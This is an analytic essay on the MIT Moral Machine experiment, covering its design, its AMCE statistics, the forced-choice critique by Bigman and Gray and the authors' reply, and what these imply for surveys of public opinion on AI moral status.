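# The Moral Machine experiment as a precedent for global surveys of AI moral status

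## What the Moral Machine was, and why it bears on AI moral status

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail and someone is bound to die. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened it in June 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions, made by some 2.3 million people, in *The Moral Machine experiment*, published in *Nature*. They described moral preferences worldwide and in three large clusters of countries.

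Other researchers have asked the public whether an AI system could itself matter morally, so that people might wrong it. Their surveys are much smaller than the Moral Machine, but the results also tend to be reported as what "people" or "the public" believe. The Moral Machine is a very large attempt to report moral opinion this way, and critics have had years to examine its weaknesses.

### From a runaway tram to a self-driving car

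The game is based on a puzzle in moral philosophy. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Most people say at once that the driver should steer towards the one man. Foot compared this case with that of a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. This would also kill one person to save five, yet most people find it appalling.

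Foot wanted to know why the two verdicts differ. She argued that the driver faces two duties of the same kind, not to injure the five and not to injure the one, and should do the least injury possible. The judge would have to injure one man in order to aid others, and the duty to aid is generally weaker than the duty not to injure. Philosophers have since invented many variants of the case, known together as the trolley problem. Foot took the common verdict on the tram for granted and looked for the principle behind it. The Moral Machine used cases like the tram, left out cases like the judge, and counted how many people chose each outcome.

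Self-driving cars, or autonomous vehicles, made the puzzle practical. A human driver in a crash has hardly any time to choose, but a manufacturer has to decide in advance how the software will respond. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked 1,928 people what that response should be, in six online surveys run between June and November 2015. The participants were US residents on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, and each earned 25 cents.

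In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The number of lives saved mattered a good deal. In the second survey, average approval was 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian. The researchers then asked participants to imagine themselves in the car with a family member and rate, on a 100-point scale, how likely they were to buy each kind of vehicle. The median was 50 for a car that would always protect its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people.

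Participants also did not want the government to impose the self-sacrificing car. Support for legal enforcement stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, and the median likelihood of buying fell from 59 for an unregulated car to 21 for a regulated one. The "social dilemma" of the title is that people approve of cars that minimise deaths and would like others to own them, but prefer to ride in a different kind of car themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that requiring cars to minimise deaths might lead to more deaths overall, because it would delay the spread of a safer technology.

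### How the platform came about and what a visitor saw

The Moral Machine began as a companion to the study, which *Science* published in June 2016. *A Study on Driverless-Car Ethics Offers a Troubling Look Into Our Values*, Caroline Lester's 2019 *New Yorker* article, recounts its early history. Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist, and Azim Shariff, a psychologist, first met in 2012 in a driverless pod in Abu Dhabi. In November 2015, they met in Boston with Jean-François Bonnefon, a French cognitive scientist, and came up with the idea of crowdsourcing the question. According to Lester, they wanted to learn what human drivers would decide if they had time to react. Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza, then students with Rahwan at the MIT Media Lab, built the site.

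The Moral Machine went online on 23 June 2016, the day the *Science* paper came out, and crashed after thirty minutes. Awad and Dsouza recall in *Inside the Moral Machine* that they made the first repairs from a taxi on their way to a conference in Chicago. Some press accounts, including Willems's *Global Survey Reveals Who We'd Prefer to Sacrifice* (2018), put the launch in 2014, which cannot be right because the surveys from which the project grew did not begin until June 2015.

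A visitor saw two drawings side by side under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" In one example, if the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor clicked on one of the two outcomes. A button opened an optional written description of the characters and their fates. Each group had one to five characters from a set of twenty, which included doctors, criminals, pregnant women, homeless people, dogs and cats.

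Each session had thirteen such dilemmas, and visitors could play as many sessions as they liked. At the end, the site showed them which character they had spared most often, which they had sacrificed most often, and how their priorities compared with the average of other users. They could share this summary with friends. They could also fill in a questionnaire on their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion, and 492,921 did. The MIT Media Lab's *Moral Machine* page also describes a separate mode that let visitors design dilemmas for others to judge.

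Awad and Dsouza write that they modelled the site on personality quizzes and designed it to encourage sharing. In a later interview, *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, Awad conceded that some of these choices were not ideal for a scientific experiment. For instance, the team would have liked to know far more about the participants, but kept questions and text to a minimum to reach more people.

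The Moral Machine site made the front page of Reddit twice, YouTube performers filmed themselves agonising over the dilemmas, and links circulated widely on Japanese Twitter and on VK, a Russian social network. Rahwan recalled in a story on the US public broadcaster KQED that 300 decisions were coming in every second at one point. The biggest spike in traffic came in early October 2016, when the site was still only in English. The team added the other nine languages between November 2016 and March 2017.

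The published totals are easy to confuse. Awad and colleagues report 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. The 2.3 million participants made about 17 decisions each, a little more than one session. An article in The Conversation mistakenly reported the 40 million decisions as 40 million people. In a talk covered by Knight Science Journalism (2017), Awad said the site had had four million visitors, three million of whom had completed the task. His talk is probably the source of some of the larger participant figures. The site stayed open after the *Nature* analysis, and the introduction to a later interview with Awad gives a total of 100 million decisions from about eight million people.

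### The machine that decides and the machine that might matter

None of those decisions concerned the car's own moral status. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines having moral status as mattering morally, if only a little, for one's own sake. Someone who smashes a parked car may wrong its owner but not the car, whereas someone who tortures a dog wrongs the dog, whoever owns it. Some authors call moral status "moral standing" or "moral considerability", and some hold that it comes in degrees, with ordinary adult humans having the highest.

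Sentience is the capacity for felt experience, such as pleasure and pain. Moral status concerns what others owe a being. Many philosophers think sentience is what gives a being moral status, or is at least enough for it, because a being that can suffer has something at stake in how others treat it. But the two are distinct, so a survey respondent can consistently say that a robot feels nothing but that it would be wrong to abuse it, or that it feels something but that this does not count for much.

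The Moral Machine cast the machine as the decision-maker, a car whose action determines whether human beings and pets live or die. Surveys of AI moral status ask instead what people may owe to the machine. The closest counterpart to the Moral Machine is *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024). The study showed 1,163 people in the United States descriptions of two artificial beings at a time and asked which it would be more morally wrong to harm. One being might have a human-like body and express no emotions, while the other had no body and expressed them freely. The format is close to that of the Moral Machine, with two columns of randomly varied features and one choice between them.

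The reversal changes what people disagree about. Moral Machine players disagreed over whom to save, but none had to doubt that the child and the old man on the crossing both had moral status. With an AI system, people first disagree about whether it can be wronged at all. Players could also picture being the pedestrian or the passenger, and will have been both many times. It is much less clear what a respondent pictures when the victim is a computer program.

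A result about whom cars should spare therefore cannot also serve as a result about what people owe to AI systems. The Moral Machine is a precedent in its method and in how people report its results. In both kinds of survey, researchers ask a short question online about a situation that hardly any respondent has faced, add up the answers, and draw a conclusion about the moral intuitions of a very large group. *Scientific American* ran its story on the *Nature* paper under the headline *Survey Polls the World*. Research on AI moral status has not had a headline quite like that, but studies that could lead to one are accumulating. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), a literature review, lists five papers with surveys on whether artificial entities might one day warrant moral consideration. More recent work such as *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers the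 beliefs of both AI researchers and the public.

### What a report of the world's opinion assumes

To get from clicks on a website to a moral view that the world holds, and from there to any use for that view, one has to assume four things:

1. An answer reveals a preference that the person actually has.
2. The people who answered stand for some wider public.
3. The average answer in a country describes its culture.
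4. The result has some bearing on what anyone should do.

The assumption about preferences already looked doubtful in the 2015 surveys, where the same people ranked one car as the most moral but would rather have bought another. It is also hard to say which preference the clicks in the Moral Machine are supposed to reveal. The question on the screen was what the car should do. On its page, the Media Lab invites people to judge, as outside observers, which outcome is more acceptable. The founding idea was to find out what human drivers would do if they had time to think. These three questions may well have different answers. Awad and Dsouza also report that some players wanted to know why the car couldn't just stop, which was not one of the options. Questions about AI systems vary at least as much, since researchers can ask whether a system feels anything, whether it is wrong to harm it, or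 whether it should have legal rights.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is self-selected, since people chose to visit the site and the researchers did not sample them from a population. They suggest that it resembles the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to try driverless cars first. That may be the right group for a carmaker to ask, but it is a much less suitable group to consult on behalf of humanity. It is less suitable still on the moral status of AI, because being an early customer gives no one a special claim to be heard on that question.

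The researchers locate each visitor by internet address, average the answers within each country and then sort the countries into groups. This method relies on an assumption about culture, because a country's average might reflect shared values, but it might also reflect which people there had heard of the game or how they understood the pictures.

Awad and Dsouza write that they wanted to start a conversation, not to prescribe the data as training material for real cars or to supplant moral philosophy. Awad and colleagues make a stronger argument in the *Nature* paper. They reason that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should resolve these dilemmas, the ethicists' work would be useless if citizens rejected the solution and kept away from the cars. This argument about acceptance suits a product that people can decline to buy. Part of it carries over to AI systems, because a law that protected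 them would also need a public prepared to live with it. But whether an AI system can suffer does not depend on how many people believe that it can. Also, people like the game's pedestrians and passengers could take part in the survey, whereas an AI system with moral status would be like the game's dogs and cats, unable to take part even though it had a great deal at stake.

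## What the choices measured

Players of the Moral Machine clicked on one of two drawings and gave no reasons. A click that saves a girl and kills an old man might reflect a view about age, sex, swerving or crossing on red. To separate these possibilities, the researchers used software to vary the contents of the drawings at random and looked for patterns across millions of clicks. The meaning of the resulting figures depends on how the software built the drawings and how the researchers averaged the clicks.

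### How the software built a dilemma

Besides the doctors, criminals and pets, the twenty characters included ordinary, elderly and large men and women, children, athletes and executives. Each session had 13 dilemmas, with two for each of six dimensions: species, number of characters, age, social status, fitness and gender. The remaining dilemma was entirely random, with any characters in any number on either side.

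Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement how the software filled the two groups. In a gender dilemma, it matched each female character with her male counterpart, such as a female doctor with a male doctor. In an age dilemma, it matched people of the same sex from different age groups. "The young" in the results therefore include some adults, because an ordinary adult facing an elderly man counted as young. A boy could face either an ordinary adult or an elderly man. Fitness dilemmas worked the same way, with large people, ordinary people and athletes in place of the age groups. Species dilemmas set humans against an equal number of pets.

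The software ranked homeless people and criminals as low in social status, ordinary men and women as neutral, and pregnant women, executives and doctors as high. The researchers stress that these ranks follow common perceptions they do not endorse. To measure status more cleanly, their main analysis leaves out every status dilemma with a criminal, a doctor or a pregnant woman, so the published result on status is mostly about executives and homeless people.

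In dilemmas about number, the software put identical groups on both sides and then added one to four characters to one of them. A player might have to choose whether to save a doctor and a girl or a doctor, a girl and two athletes. That is much easier than choosing between one child and three pensioners, which could come up only in the random dilemma.

Three more features varied within each of these scenes. Either group could be the one that would die if the car stayed on course, and the other would die if it swerved. Either group could be inside the car, or both could be on foot. The crossing could have no signal, or the pedestrians in a given group could be crossing legally or illegally. This makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions of every basic scene. With 1,421,927 basic scenes, the total comes to 25,594,686, the "26 million" possibilities in the *Nature* paper. Scenes about number make up 82%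 of the total because they can combine so many characters. Age has only 461 basic scenes, though players saw age dilemmas as often as number dilemmas.

The researchers also ruled out some combinations, such as passengers against other passengers, which would have required a second car. Every outcome was death, and symbols for injury and for an unknown fate appeared only in the mode where visitors designed their own dilemmas. Players knew for certain who everyone was and who would die, and they could not answer that both groups should have an equal chance.

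### From clicks to an effect

In conjoint analysis, researchers vary many features of the options at once and infer from people's choices how much each feature matters. Political scientists use it to study choices between options such as candidates for office. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced its most common measure in *Causal inference in conjoint analysis* (2014) and applied it to voters' choices and to attitudes toward immigrants.

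This measure is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. In the Moral Machine, choosing a group means sparing it. For age, the measure is

AMCE = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old)

Here P(spared | young) is the probability that players spare a group, given that it is the younger of the two. Both probabilities average over everything else in the scene. Written out more fully, the calculation takes the difference between young and old within each combination *x* of the other features, and weights it by how often that combination occurs:

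AMCE = Σ [P(spared | young, *x*) − P(spared | old, *x*)] × P(*x*)

Random assignment made young and old groups equally likely to be in the car, to cross on red or to stand where the car would hit them if it swerved, so these factors cannot explain why players spared one group more often than the other. The researchers corrected for cases where assignment was not fully random. Passengers cannot jaywalk, for example, so the researchers compared them with pedestrians only in scenes without a signal.

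The estimate is sound under three assumptions:

- A player's answer to a dilemma does not depend on the dilemmas that came before it.
- It does not depend on which outcome appears on the left and which on the right.
- The software assigned the features at random, and every combination of interest could occur.

Awad and colleagues tested all three. They estimated the effects separately for each of the 13 positions in a session and for the left-hand and right-hand drawings. The estimates were very similar, and where they differed, the effects still had the same direction. The mix of scenes players saw almost matched the mix the software should have produced. Because players who had seen a summary of their choices might change their behaviour, the researchers also repeated the analysis with only each person's first completed session, and found effects in the same directions and of roughly the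 same sizes.

The researchers also checked whether players could recognise the characters. Effects were larger among players who opened the written description, and the researchers infer that they may have underestimated the effects overall. That may be right, but players who open a description may also be more careful in their choices.

The age effect was 0.49, which is the difference between the probability that players spared the younger group and the probability that they spared the older one. The standard error was 0.0008, so chance variation hardly matters. Every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, and players had to spare exactly one, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Players therefore spared the younger group in about 74.5% of these dilemmas and the older group in 25.5%, which means they spared the young almost three times as often. The 0.49 is not the share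 of people who would save the young, and it does not mean that players saved the young 49% more often.

The size of the effect also depends on the rule that young always faced old. If both groups had been the same age in half of the dilemmas, age could not have decided those, so players would have spared each group half the time. The overall probability of sparing a young group would then fall to about 0.62 and that of sparing an old group would rise to about 0.38, making the AMCE about 0.25, even though nobody's opinion had changed. The researchers write in the supplement that adding such dilemmas in equal numbers would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, leave the effect of number unchanged, and increase those of swerving, riding in the car and crossing legally. Comparing an AMCE from the Moral Machine with one from a survey in which both options may share a feature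 therefore requires an adjustment.

### The nine effects

Awad and colleagues give exact figures for age and for staying on course, and show the other effects as bars on a chart. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), which compares the human results with those of chatbots, gives rounded figures for these. Its figures for number, law and gender vary from passage to passage, so those three are especially rough. The last column converts each effect into the share of opposed dilemmas in which players took the favoured side.

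| Players favoured | Over | AMCE | Share of dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pets | about 0.6 | about 80% |
| More characters | Fewer characters | about 0.6 | about 80% |
| The young | The elderly | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Legal crossers | Illegal crossers | 0.3 to 0.4 | 65% to 70% |
| Higher status | Lower status | about 0.3 | about 65% |
| The fit | The large | about 0.2 | about 60% |
| Females | Males | about 0.1 | about 55% |
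| Pedestrians | Passengers | about 0.1 | about 55% |
| Staying on course | Swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

Awad and colleagues single out the top three as possible "building blocks" for machine ethics. The ranking, though, applies to the particular contrasts tested, not to age or fitness in general. The age gap between a boy and an old man is much wider than the gap between a boy and his father, and the published age effect averages over both. If the software had used only the widest gap, the effect might well have been larger. The effect of number is likewise an average over one to four extra characters, and it happens to match the effect of two.

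The researchers then tested whether preferences varied with personal characteristics, using the 492,921 players who filled in the questionnaire. They compared groups on one characteristic at a time: the oldest quarter against the youngest, the most religious against the least, the most progressive against the most conservative, incomes above $80,000 against those below $10,000, graduate degrees against at most a high school education or vocational training, and women against men. None of the nine effects reversed direction in any comparison. Men and women both favoured female characters, for example, but women did so more strongly.

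When the researchers put all six characteristics into one regression, every coefficient was below 0.1. Gender and religion made the most difference. Awad and colleagues report in their manuscript that more religious players were more inclined to spare humans over pets, and less inclined to favour people who crossed legally. The units are confusing because the *Nature* paper gives the difference between men and women in sparing female characters as 0.06%, but the outcome is a yes-or-no choice, so a coefficient of 0.06 would normally mean six percentage points. Six points would be small compared with the effect of a character's age, but not compared with the effect of a character's gender, which is only about 0.1 in total.

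The researchers conclude that individual variations are "theoretically important, but not essential information for policymakers." This goes further than the evidence, because they compared group averages, and two groups can have the same average even if the people within each disagree completely. If a quarter of the women and a quarter of the men always spared the old, comparing women with men would not reveal it.

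### An average is not a majority

Each player has an individual effect for each feature. Someone who always spares the younger group has an age effect of 1, someone who always spares the older group has −1, and someone who ignores age has 0. Awad and colleagues note that players could weigh all nine features or follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car drive on. A player who follows that rule has an effect of 1 for staying on course and 0 for everything else. If every player answers the same number of dilemmas, the published AMCE is the average of these individual effects.

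The same AMCE of 0.49 can therefore result from very different preferences. There might be a consensus, with everyone moderately favouring the young but letting the traffic signal or the car's course decide about half the time. Or 49% of players might always spare the young while the other 51% do not care about age. Or there might be a deep moral conflict, with 74.5% always sparing the young and 25.5% always sparing the old.

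It can even have the opposite sign from what most people want. Imagine 100 players who face dilemmas between men and women. Sixty of them slightly favour women, but only as a tie-breaker: they decide by the other features whenever they can, and sex settles the matter in just 5% of dilemmas. Their individual effect is 0.05. The other forty always spare men, whatever else is going on, and have an effect of −1. The AMCE for women is then

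0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × (−1) = 0.03 − 0.40 = −0.37

Players spare the men in 68.5% of the dilemmas, although 60% of the players prefer to save women. In a headline, the 68.5% would read as a clear preference for saving men.

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, made this objection to how political scientists read their results. They proved that an AMCE can indicate the opposite of what the majority prefers, even if every respondent is perfectly rational. Imai had already gone through their example in *Conjoint Controversy* (2020), a set of slides for a methodology conference. In the example, five voters rank four candidates, a man and a woman from each of the two American parties. Three voters care most about party. They put both Republicans above both Democrats, and within each party they put the man first. The other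 two care most about gender and put both women above both men.

So three of the five voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party, and men win three of the four possible contests between a man and a woman. Yet the AMCE for being male is −1/15, because the two voters who favour women always choose the woman over the man, while the three who favour men often choose by party instead.

Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, three of whom had devised the measure or its theory, defended it. They accept that an AMCE does not show what the majority prefers, but argue that students of elections have more need to know what it does measure, which is how much a feature changes a candidate's expected share of the vote. Candidates differ in many ways at once, so a preference matters at the polls only if it is strong enough to compete with others. Most voters might prefer a right-handed candidate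 to an otherwise identical left-handed one, but it would be odd to conclude that handedness decides elections, and an AMCE near zero would correctly suggest that it doesn't. Imai concludes that the two camps disagree about which quantity is worth knowing, not about the method, and that the answer depends on the application.

The AMCE is a good measure of how often a crowd of players would spare the young in dilemmas like these. But the experiment has no election and no natural counterpart to a vote share. People who cite the Moral Machine usually want to know what most people think, or how many would object to a given rule, and for that they need the number of people on each side.

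The published effects put some limits on that number. Nobody's individual effect can exceed 1, so an average of 0.6 requires at least 60% of players to lean in that direction. The two largest effects, for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer, therefore imply a majority among the players. The age effect requires only 49% to favour the young. A majority for the old is still implausible, since it would take 49% who always spare the young and 51% who favour the old very slightly. The gender effect requires only 10%, and most players could realistically have had no preference, or the opposite one. Abramson and colleagues provide a more general method for calculating such bounds.

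A session had only two dilemmas about gender, and the average player completed little more than one session, so the clicks alone can't show whether someone who spared the women both times had a firm rule, had a mild preference, or was thinking about the traffic signal. The questionnaire included sliders on which players could rate how much each of the nine features mattered to them. These ratings could have helped, but the *Nature* paper leaves them out of its analysis.

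Other researchers have looked for groups of respondents with distinct preferences. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) reanalyses a conjoint survey about which immigrants Americans would admit. Country of origin made little difference to one group of respondents, while others strongly preferred Germans to Iraqis. An overall AMCE for country of origin would average the two into a moderate preference that might describe few respondents.

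Some recent surveys avoid at least part of the confusion by reporting marginal means, the shares of cases in which respondents chose an option with a given feature. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in which 14,239 people each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, reports marginal means first and puts AMCEs in the supplement. For the Moral Machine's age dilemmas, the marginal means are 74.5% and 25.5%. These are harder to misread than the AMCE of 0.49, and they don't depend on which group is the baseline. But a marginal mean is still an average over people, and a reader who sees that players spared the young 74.5% of the time may well conclude wrongly that 74.5% of people would spare the young.

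This can matter a great deal when chatbots are compared with people. Ahmad and Takemoto put Moral Machine dilemmas to 52 language models and measured how far each model's nine AMCEs lay from the human ones. The GPT-4 models scored above 0.9 for sparing humans over pets, against a human figure of about 0.6, and the researchers describe this as a substantially stronger preference than people have. The human figure is an average over millions of people, though, and a great many of them may always have saved humans over pets, which would give each of them an effect of 1. To score 0.6, a single model would have to choose pets over humans in a good share of the dilemmas, either because other considerations outweighed species or because it sometimes answered at random. Its score would then be closer to the human average, but the model would not necessarily resemble any actual person more closely.

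Conjoint surveys about the moral status of AI can mislead in the same way. One such survey, by Ladak, Harris and Anthis, asked which of two artificial beings it would be more wrong to harm. Suppose that 30% of respondents always choose the being that expresses emotions, and that the other 70% think no machine can be wronged and click at random. The AMCE for emotional expression would be 0.30. It would be accurate to report that people care more on average about AI systems that show emotion, but most of these imaginary respondents do not care about any AI system.

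### Certain deaths and uncertain crashes

In the Moral Machine, a preference counts as strong if it often prevails over the other features in the scene. An AMCE does not measure how much worse one death is than another. A car's software would need this information because it would hardly ever be certain that anyone was going to die.

Suppose a car must take either a 10% chance of killing a child or a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. If the child's death is *w* times as bad as the pensioner's, the expected harm is 0.1 × *w* for endangering the child and 0.5 for endangering the pensioner, so endangering the child does less expected harm if *w* is below 5. Someone who thinks the child's death is slightly worse would therefore disagree with someone who thinks it is a hundred times worse about what the car should do. In the Moral Machine, both would have saved the child, because one of the two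 was certain to die. Even if every player had always spared the young, giving an AMCE of 1, the result would not show whether *w* was 1.1 or 100.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed certainty about who the characters were and what would happen to them. They call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. This is fair, since the experiment already had 26 million scenes, but it means the results cover a situation that cars will rarely encounter. Schuessler also discusses probability in a critical article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, *The probability problems of the Moral Machine Experiment*.

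In work on risk ethics, Krügel takes up the objection that a debate about unavoidable accidents misses much of the problem, because road traffic involves risks rather than certain outcomes. A car that passes a cyclist a little closer to the middle of the road shifts some risk from the cyclist to oncoming traffic. It does this on every trip, nearly always without an accident. Automated cars could make such shifts deliberately, whereas human drivers mostly act on impulse.

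LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) adds an objection about scale. Moral Machine players chose what a single car should do, as if the only change were that a machine had replaced the human driver. They were never asked to choose a rule for every car running the same software, which is the choice a manufacturer makes. A risk that looks negligible on one trip becomes a predictable number of deaths over a billion trips, and people may reasonably feel differently about the two.

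Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments for dismissing trolley cases, including that they will never happen and that they pose the wrong question. A case with certain outcomes can at least isolate which features people consider relevant. If players had ignored age when a death was certain, there would be little reason to expect age to matter to them when a death was merely possible. So the age effect is some evidence that many players would want software to consider age when it distributes risk. The design made it especially hard to find out how much weight they would want age to have. The age dilemmas always had equal numbers on both sides, and the number dilemmas had the same characters on both sides, plus a few extra on one side. Only in the random dilemma, one in every thirteen, might a player have to choose between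 one child and two pensioners, or between one child and five.

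## Forced choice and the answer respondents could not give

Players of the Moral Machine who thought a car should ignore age or sex had no way to say so, because they had to save one group or the other. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, two psychologists at the University of North Carolina, suspected that this forced choice had produced some of the preferences the experiment found. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), they put similar questions to new participants and gave some of them an extra answer to choose from.

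### An option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, an online panel. The two samples roughly matched their countries' populations in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers excluded 647 people who failed at least one attention check. The remaining 2,352 answered general questions, without drawings, about what self-driving cars should do, one for each of the Moral Machine's features except species.

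The researchers randomly assigned 1,129 participants to a forced version, in which they had to choose whether a car would kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally. In the forced version, 87.7% chose to save the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

Answers to the other questions shifted too. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) reports the figures for age and number from the study's supplement. When forced to choose, 96.1% of respondents saved children over elderly people. With the equality option, 22.2% saved the children, 0.5% saved the elderly and 77.3% chose equality. Even the share who saved more lives fell from 99.6% to 60.0%, with 39.7% choosing equality.

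Bigman and Gray write that their forced version closely matched the Moral Machine's results. The direction matched, but Moral Machine players spared the female characters in only about 55% of gender dilemmas, far below the 87.7% in the forced version. This difference would be expected if most people favour women only as a tie-breaker, since the forced question specified nothing but sex. When people could choose equality, almost none chose to favour women, so a preference can be widespread even though hardly anyone wants a car to act on it.

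One worry about these results is that "treat equally" sounds as if nobody dies. In their second study, Bigman and Gray reworded the option for 843 Americans on Mechanical Turk, so that the car would decide whom to kill and whom to save "without considering whether it is a man or a woman". Large majorities still chose this for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), and a smaller majority did for age (61.1%). But 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law, and 81.6% wanted to save more lives, while 17.9% chose equality on number. The supplement prints the rows for number the wrong way round, as Bigman confirmed to Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair.

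In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of participants, but this was also a forced choice. Someone who wanted cars to spare children but ignore gender and status had to choose between a car that ignored all three features and one that considered all three. The result is good evidence against considering these features together, but it provides little evidence about age alone.

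Bigman and Gray also imagine a Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but that would not mean people want to share the road with racist cars. Bigman and Gray think the same reasoning applies to sex, age and class. The analogy seems weaker for age. Between a fifth and two fifths of their participants saved the young even when they could choose equality, and the familiar argument for doing so, that a child has more life left to lose, has no counterpart for race.

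### The reply and the sliders

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) responded in the same issue of *Nature* with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They agreed that the way researchers measure preferences can affect what they find, and then turned this point against the equality option. In the first study, the word "kill" appears in both of the unequal answers and vanishes from the equal one. An equally accurate wording, they suggest, would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds a good deal less attractive. Even the milder rewording in the second study seemed to matter. On half of the questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than before. (The version printed in *Nature* garbles this as a decrease "by 16 percentage points to 27%".)

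The wording may not explain the whole drop, because the samples also differed. The first study surveyed a rough cross-section of two countries, while the second used a convenience sample of Americans with an average age of 35. To isolate the effect of the wording, the researchers would have had to randomly assign the two versions within one sample. Even after the drop, majorities still favored equality on gender, fitness, status and age.

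Awad and colleagues also argue that players could have expressed a belief in equality through their clicks. Every scene varied at least two features, so a player who thought cars should ignore age could decide by something else. If millions had done this, the age effect would have been close to zero.

Indifference to age would show up in the Moral Machine's results if nearly all players ignored age, but not if only some did. The published age effect of 0.49 is an average, so about half of the players could have ignored age. The site also never told players that ignoring a feature would count as an answer.

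The argument raises a problem for Bigman and Gray, though. If their participants had played the Moral Machine and acted on their stated views, 22.2% would always have spared the young, 0.5% would always have spared the old, and the rest would have ignored age. The effect would then have been 0.222 − 0.005 = 0.217, less than half the observed one. With the answers from the second study, it would have been about 0.39. Either the Moral Machine's players had a stronger preference for saving the young than these participants did, or many people who endorse equality in a questionnaire don't act on it when they see a child and an old man on a crossing.

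Awad and colleagues had more direct evidence from a page of sliders that players could fill in after a session. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and players who wanted equal treatment could put it in the middle. The data cover 585,531 players who moved at least one slider.

Answers clearly favored humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and legal over illegal crossers. For staying on course, pedestrians, fitness and gender, the most common position was the middle. Awad and colleagues read this as confirming which of the Moral Machine's preferences were strong and which were weak. The two sets of results clearly differed only on social status. Players had tended to save high-status characters, but on the slider they most often chose equality. Awad and colleagues suggest that the clicks may show an implicit bias, and that players would probably be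 unhappy if a car acted on it.

However, the site started each slider at a rough estimate of the player's preference, based on the decisions they had just made, rather than in the middle. Someone who had twice spared the child would find the age slider already on the baby's side and would have to move it to choose equality. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspect a commitment and consistency bias, since people may not want to contradict what they have just done.

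More than 99% of the players who saw the page moved at least one of its nine sliders, but only 190,862, about a third, moved the slider that was adjusted least. Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for each slider with only the players who had moved it, and found a similar pattern. This excludes people who clicked past the page without thinking, but it doesn't remove the influence of the starting position, because someone who drags a slider towards the middle may stop short of it. It also excludes anyone who wanted equality and found the slider already in the middle.

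The result for social status supports the slider data, because many of those sliders must have started on the high-status side and players moved them to the middle anyway. The starting positions can therefore hardly explain the whole age result, though they may well have inflated it. Randomising the starting positions would have made it possible to measure any inflation.

The two sets of results are closer than the exchange suggests, and the main remaining dispute is about age. For gender, fitness and status, equality was the most common answer both on the sliders and in Bigman and Gray's surveys. Most people in the second survey favoured those who obeyed the law, as players did on the slider.

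Researchers who compare chatbots with people have mostly overlooked this. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the Moral Machine "a validated instrument" and scores models against its results. A model that ignored social status would score lower for it, even though ignoring status was the players' most common answer when a slider let them give it.

### What equal treatment would have a car do

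Bigman and Gray explain that a car could treat people equally by ignoring features such as gender and age, or by failing to detect them. This rules out certain reasons for a decision, but the car still has to do something. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) take up this problem in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. They argue that people want impartiality in the philosopher Bernard Gert's sense, in which a choice is impartial if a certain sort of consideration does not influence it. Impartiality only excludes considerations, so it needs a decision rule to complete it.

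Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. An impartial car must not consider their sex. It could stay on course and kill the woman, pick one of them at random, or alternate between staying on course and swerving from one such crash to the next. All three rules are impartial, but only the random choice gives the woman and the man the same chance of survival in this crash. If "equal" means equal chances, then staying on course is impartial but does not treat them equally.

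The difference matters even more when one group is larger. If a car chose at random between killing one person and killing three, it would kill the three half the time. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair doubt that the 39.7% who chose equality on the number question wanted this, since almost nobody in the same study wanted to save fewer people. They expected that support for equality might disappear if researchers told participants plainly that "equal" meant random.

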